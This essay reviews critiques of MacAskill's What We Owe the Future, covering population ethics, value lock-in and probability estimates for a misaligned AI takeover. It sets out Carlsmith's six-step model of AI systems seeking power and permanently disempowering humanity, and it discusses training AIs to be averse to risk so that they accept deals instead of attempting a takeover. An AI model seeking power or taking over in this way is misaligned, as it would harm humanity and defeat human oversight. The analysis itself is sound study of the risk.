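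Plant answered that he had claimed only that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism, not that it leaves no case. He still considered the challenge severe in practice, because the movement's main cause was preventing existential risks so that many happy generations could exist. Malde replied that existential risk includes bad futures in which people survive, such as an authoritarian state using AI to control the world. He thought those who accept neutrality should move some money from preventing pure extinction risks to preventing these futures.

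Malde has the stronger argument about longtermism, but Plant's complaint about the book still holds. A reader who accepted that "future people count" because of the example of a child cut by broken glass has not yet agreed that creating more children would be good.

### A good future or a long one

MacAskill concedes much the same in the book. He writes that someone who accepts neutrality might think it much more important to make the future good while civilisation lasts than to make civilisation last longer. That person could still want to prevent extinction to protect people now alive, or because extinction would end art and science, but would not regard the absence of future generations as a loss in itself. In the conclusion that Steele quotes, Setiya says that people should care about improving the lives of those who will exist. He adds that society may be doing far too little about lethal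 pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in.

Suppose 8 trillion people will live whatever happens, and locking in bad values would reduce each person's wellbeing by a tenth. The total loss would equal 800 billion lives. Cutting the probability of lock-in by one in a million would be worth 800,000 lives in expectation. That is a hundred times as much as the same cut in extinction risk is worth if only people now alive count. Setiya's objection therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction far more than it weakens the case for preventing lock-in.

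That calculation assumes that a future can be worse even though different people live in it. Wolfendale defends this by saying that we can owe something to whoever comes after us without knowing who they will be. The calculation also assumes that lock-in wouldn't change how many people live. But Broome argued that global warming will probably change the size of the population so much that a neutralist has to call it neutral rather than bad, and a regime lasting thousands of years could easily change it as much. To condemn lock-in, Setiya needs a less "greedy" version of neutrality, one that can call an outcome bad even when it changes the size of the population.

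MacAskill classes a misaligned AI takeover as a trajectory change. But if it killed everyone, no later generations would live worse lives because of it, so for a neutralist the human loss would be much the same as in any other extinction.

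## The dispute over AI and value lock-in, 2022 to 2026

Someone can agree that value lock-in would be terrible and still doubt that anyone alive today can influence values thousands of years from now. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. He thinks people can still shape society's values but that AI may soon fix them in place.

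### Molten glass

The philosopher Eric Schliesser reviewed the book in a series of posts on the blog Crooked Timber from November 2022. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and that elsewhere in the book he describes the modern world as close to a single global culture. MacAskill likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an era when philosophies competed before the culture grew more rigid. Schliesser points out that this era is also known as the Warring States period, and thinks that rival values flourish when no empire rules. He therefore argues that anyone who fears rigidity should ask which institutions prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. He complains that MacAskill largely ignores institutions and treats technology as the cause of lock-in, although the invention of writing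 greatly increased the variety of ideas.

The example of writing is a weak objection, because MacAskill is worried about how long ideas last, not how many there are. Unlike a text, an AGI with fixed goals and an army might be able to stop people from reinterpreting it. Schliesser makes a stronger objection to a paper MacAskill cites on how long an AGI-run institution could last. The paper's argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, which Schliesser thinks amounts to assuming world peace. However, the book also describes how lock-in could happen without such an agreement, if one country or company pulls far ahead of the rest.

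### The record of past attempts

Plant finds no historical example in the book that convincingly meets MacAskill's tests of significance, persistence and contingency. He doubts that abolition depended on a few campaigners, since many people seem to have had the ideas behind other rights movements at about the same time. If the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, a generous estimate, and abolition lasts a million years, its contingency is 300/1,000,000, or 0.0003. Ending slavery that early would be a magnificent achievement, but it wouldn't show that anyone can shape the world a million years from now.

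Piper asks how many people tried to shape the distant future and failed. She accepts the founding of the United States as a longtermist success, but wonders how many governments with similar ambitions collapsed, even just in France. She also notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell has spent over a decade trying to work out how much good deworming pills do, and is still very unsure.

MacAskill's interest in changing values makes sense to her if people soon build superintelligent machines that steer civilisation by today's values, because changing those values now could then matter for a very long time. Without that kind of lock-in, she sees little longtermist case for trying.

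Some arithmetic supports her. If a society has a 0.1 percent chance each year of abandoning a particular value, that value has an even chance of surviving about 700 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the annual chance of abandonment must be below about one in 1.4 million. MacAskill thinks AGI could achieve this. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that error correction could stop an AGI's goals from changing, reducing the rate of decay to essentially zero.

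If MacAskill is right, past failures are weaker evidence than Plant suggests, but past successes don't support his case either, and it then depends on a technology that nobody had when he wrote the book. Plant thinks this sounds like special pleading, since people always believe their own time is special. He also notes that MacAskill had argued against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually pivotal time.

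### Lifland's estimates

Some reviewers shared MacAskill's worldview and still thought he had the priorities wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland made this case in detail in September 2022. Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, compared his own probabilities for this century with those in one of the book's endnotes:

| Event this century | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 3% | 35% |
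| Stagnation | 35% | 5% |
| Transformative AI | about 33% | 80% |

Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. MacAskill gave no probability for it, so Lifland inferred one by adding MacAskill's 3 percent for AI takeover to his 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth.

Lifland's 35 percent comes from six steps set out by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

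- People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks useful for gaining power: 80 percent.
- They have strong incentives to build and deploy it: 85 percent.
- Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but looks attractive to deploy: 75 percent.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 90 percent.
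- They permanently disempower humanity: 80 percent.
- This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the future's potential value: 95 percent.

The product is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.349, or about 35 percent. Lifland first published 40 percent because of a multiplication error, which he corrected in a footnote.

The result is sensitive to small changes. Taking ten percentage points off every step lowers it to 16 percent. Carlsmith first estimated 5 percent for the period to 2070 and had raised his estimate above 10 percent by May 2022. Lifland says he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 percent after more thought. MacAskill's 3 percent is low compared with these figures, but all of them are personal judgements.

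MacAskill's and Lifland's estimates differ partly because of their timelines, but mostly because they disagree about how hard it is to control AI. If transformative AI arrives, the chance of takeover is 9 percent on MacAskill's figures (3/33) and 44 percent on Lifland's (35/80). If MacAskill accepted Lifland's timelines and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise only from 3 percent to about 7 percent.

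The figures for stagnation depend much more on timelines, since an 80 percent chance of transformative AI leaves at most 20 percent for stagnation. Lifland also expects that some countries would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement if growth stalled. He thinks MacAskill overrates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it could prevent stagnation, while Lifland thinks it would be bad.

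### Better values or controllable AI

Piper explains why the likelihood of AI takeover affects what longtermists should prioritize. If developers can set an AI's goals, it is crucial that people have good values when they do so. If developers can't, the AI's values will bear little resemblance to anyone's, and improving today's values won't help. She expects that developers won't be able to set those goals, and concludes that improving human values isn't a longtermist priority.

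Lifland's numbers support a somewhat weaker conclusion. He thinks transformative AI is much more likely than MacAskill does, so on his figures humans build it and keep control of it in 45 percent of futures (80 − 35), compared with 30 percent on MacAskill's. Better values could therefore matter in more futures on Lifland's view. But his estimate of the chance of takeover is almost twelve times MacAskill's, which strengthens the case for work on control far more than the case for work on values.

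The choice also depends on how good the future would be if humans stayed in control. In the same endnote, MacAskill put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 percent of the best feasible future. He contrasted this with Toby Ord's view that humanity has about even odds of getting close to the best future if it avoids catastrophe. Lifland leaned towards Ord but put the chance at about 15 percent.

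Suppose the best future is worth 100 points, a future under human control is worth 1, and a takeover leaves nothing of value. Eliminating a 3 percent risk of takeover then adds 0.03 points, while raising the value of the human future from 1 to 2 adds 0.97. If the human future is instead worth 15 and the risk is 35 percent, eliminating the risk adds 5.25 points, while raising the value of the human future to 16 adds only 0.65. The case for MacAskill's priorities thus rests as much on his pessimism about the quality of the future as on his optimism about control. Neither calculation accounts for how hard these improvements would be to achieve.

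### MacAskill's replies in 2022

Lifland worried that newcomers who came to effective altruism through the book would feel tricked if they then found that most people there ranked AI far above the book's other causes. MacAskill had conceded in his launch thread that he had written almost nothing in the book about ranking priorities. He had also argued that a ranking would make the book less timeless, because priorities could change within a few years. He mainly wanted to answer people who thought it was crazy to believe anyone could improve the long-term future.

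In the same thread, he gave four reasons for moderate optimism about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend:

- AI itself would help a lot with safety research.
- Society is very cautious about new technology, and governments are happy to slow it down.
- He was fairly sceptical that AGI would come very soon or that its abilities would then shoot up extremely fast.
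- The arguments that alignment is extremely hard hadn't convinced him.

Lifland shared the hope that AI would help with safety research but was unsure how much it would help. The second and third reasons depend on society having time to react, so they weaken if AGI arrives quickly.

MacAskill never fully answered Lifland's review. In a comment on 6 September 2022, he called it an excellent example of constructive criticism and apologised for being too busy to engage properly.

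### Does AI risk need longtermism?

In April 2022, before the book came out, Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that there was no need to persuade people to care about the year 30,000 before warning them about AI. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2052. If that forecast was right, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill his readers and everyone they knew.

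He argued that longtermism rarely changes what people should do. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth as much as saving about 7,000 people alive today, which good charities could do for $30 million. He doubted that longtermists were asking for that much money to reduce the risk by so little. His argument also makes Setiya's comparison of two rescues less relevant to actual spending.

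In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that even people who cared only about the next 20 years should want far more done about global catastrophes. But he preferred to promote the goal of protecting future generations, because the best way to achieve it could change. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined only to save their own lives might lose interest. They might also overlook the danger that humanity solves alignment and then uses AI to lock in bad values. MacAskill thought this danger put a large share of the future's expected value at risk.

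He also worried that some people would decide the gamble was worth taking. Suppose a woman expects to live another 50 years, and AI has a 90 percent chance of giving her 50 more and a 10 percent chance of killing her now. If it is built, she stands to lose 5 years on average and gain 45. If only people alive today matter, it could make sense to take the same gamble on everyone's behalf. Someone who also cares about the trillions of people who might live later has a much stronger reason to reduce the 10 percent risk before building AI. This is MacAskill's best answer to Alexander, because it shows that longtermism can affect how fast people should want to build AI, even if everyone agrees that the danger is near.

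By 2025 MacAskill had moved closer to Alexander's view. In an essay on the future of effective altruism, he wrote that so much would change so quickly that longtermism no longer made much difference to the case, as long as people had ordinary concern for future generations.

### What MacAskill changed by 2025

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he had "really changed" his view on timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He now works on AI at Forethought, a research organisation. In his paper on the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capabilities, he considers what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade. He argues that human research effort grows by about 5 percent a year, while better algorithms alone make AI roughly ten times more efficient each year. Once AI does most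 of the research, total research effort would therefore grow at close to AI's rate.

MacAskill also largely gave up his doubts about the hinge of history. He had thought it very unlikely that anyone would live at such an important time. Over several years, he informally compared that kind of reasoning with forecasts based on how particular technologies work, and decided that the forecasts had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. This is weak evidence, because he kept no formal score and could have remembered the successes more easily. His better answer to Plant is that AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so it is a specific reason to expect unusually fast progress in these years.

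MacAskill's estimate of the risk from AI changed much less. He later put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent, a range that includes his earlier estimate of 3 percent for an AI takeover. He had been unsure whether to speed up AI, but came to recommend slowing the intelligence explosion.

MacAskill kept his concern about lock-in and said more about how it could happen. One country might use automated factories to outgrow all the others until it was in effect a world government. He considered the danger of a small human group seizing power roughly comparable to that of a takeover by misaligned AI. This gives him an answer to Schliesser's objection about world peace, though the world-government scenario depends on rivals being unable or unwilling to stop the leading country.

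### Better futures

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, expand on the endnote's pessimism about the quality of the future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, he argues that the best futures are a narrow target that humanity could easily miss, and that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring survival.

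In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, or how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. It is as if three equally important coin tosses determined how good the future would be, and one took place this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's summary of the paper lists AGI-enforced institutions, concentrated power, space settlement and the first immortal beings among the possible causes. MacAskill isn't confident that these things will happen.

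*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that knowing when lock-in will happen doesn't help anyone control its outcome. It grants that such events could have very lasting effects but finds no evidence that people could predict whether those effects would be good. MacAskill accepts part of the burden of proof. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he writes that the case depends on the concrete actions people can take, and he calls the ones he lists only potential actions. Three years after Piper asked how often such efforts succeed, he still had no full answer.

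His proposals did become more specific. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill says he wants AI systems to have some broad concern for society without promoting a particular moral view. He also suggests training them to be averse to risk, so that a misaligned AI would accept a deal instead of attempting a takeover. An AI that simply wanted as much money as possible, and had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt, while a risk-averse AI would settle for less.

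The problem that worries Piper and Lifland also applies to this proposal, because developers who can't reliably give an AI the goals they want may not be able to make it risk-averse either. Wiblin's summary of the interview includes a partial answer, that AIs already pick up some aversion to risk from human data.

MacAskill still opposes locking in today's best guesses about morality. His alternative, "viatopia", is a society that can steer itself towards something good without having chosen a final destination. He also thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country building superintelligence alone, because the members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five countries had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about one in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, since the same technology could push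 them all in the same direction. MacAskill is now working on how institutions can keep power and values diverse, the question Schliesser accused him of neglecting.

### Shorter timelines

The 2022 estimates of when transformative AI would arrive now look very cautious. Lifland gave it only a 10 to 15 percent chance of arriving within ten years. He later co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027. Because he helped write it, the scenario isn't an independent judgement on his dispute with MacAskill. It also doesn't show who was right about alignment, where they disagreed most.

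Shorter timelines weaken the charge that work on AI risk sacrifices people today for remote benefits. An AI takeover in 2090 would kill few of the people who were alive when the book came out, but one in 2030 could kill nearly all of them. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that an AI takeover will soon kill all 8 billion people. Reducing that risk by a hundredth, to 2.97 percent, would save 2.4 million lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, a health charity would need $12 billion to save as many. This comparison counts only people alive today, though nobody knows what such a reduction in risk would cost.

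The case for preventing lock-in still depends mostly on people in the distant future. If bad values reduced everyone's wellbeing by a tenth, 8 trillion future people would together lose a thousand times as much as the 8 billion alive now.

Shorter timelines weaken Piper's worry that changes in values fade. If a change has a 1 percent chance of being undone each year, it has about a 95 percent chance of lasting until AI locks it in if lock-in is five years away, compared with 45 percent if lock-in is 80 years away. But campaigners would then have only five years to bring the change about.
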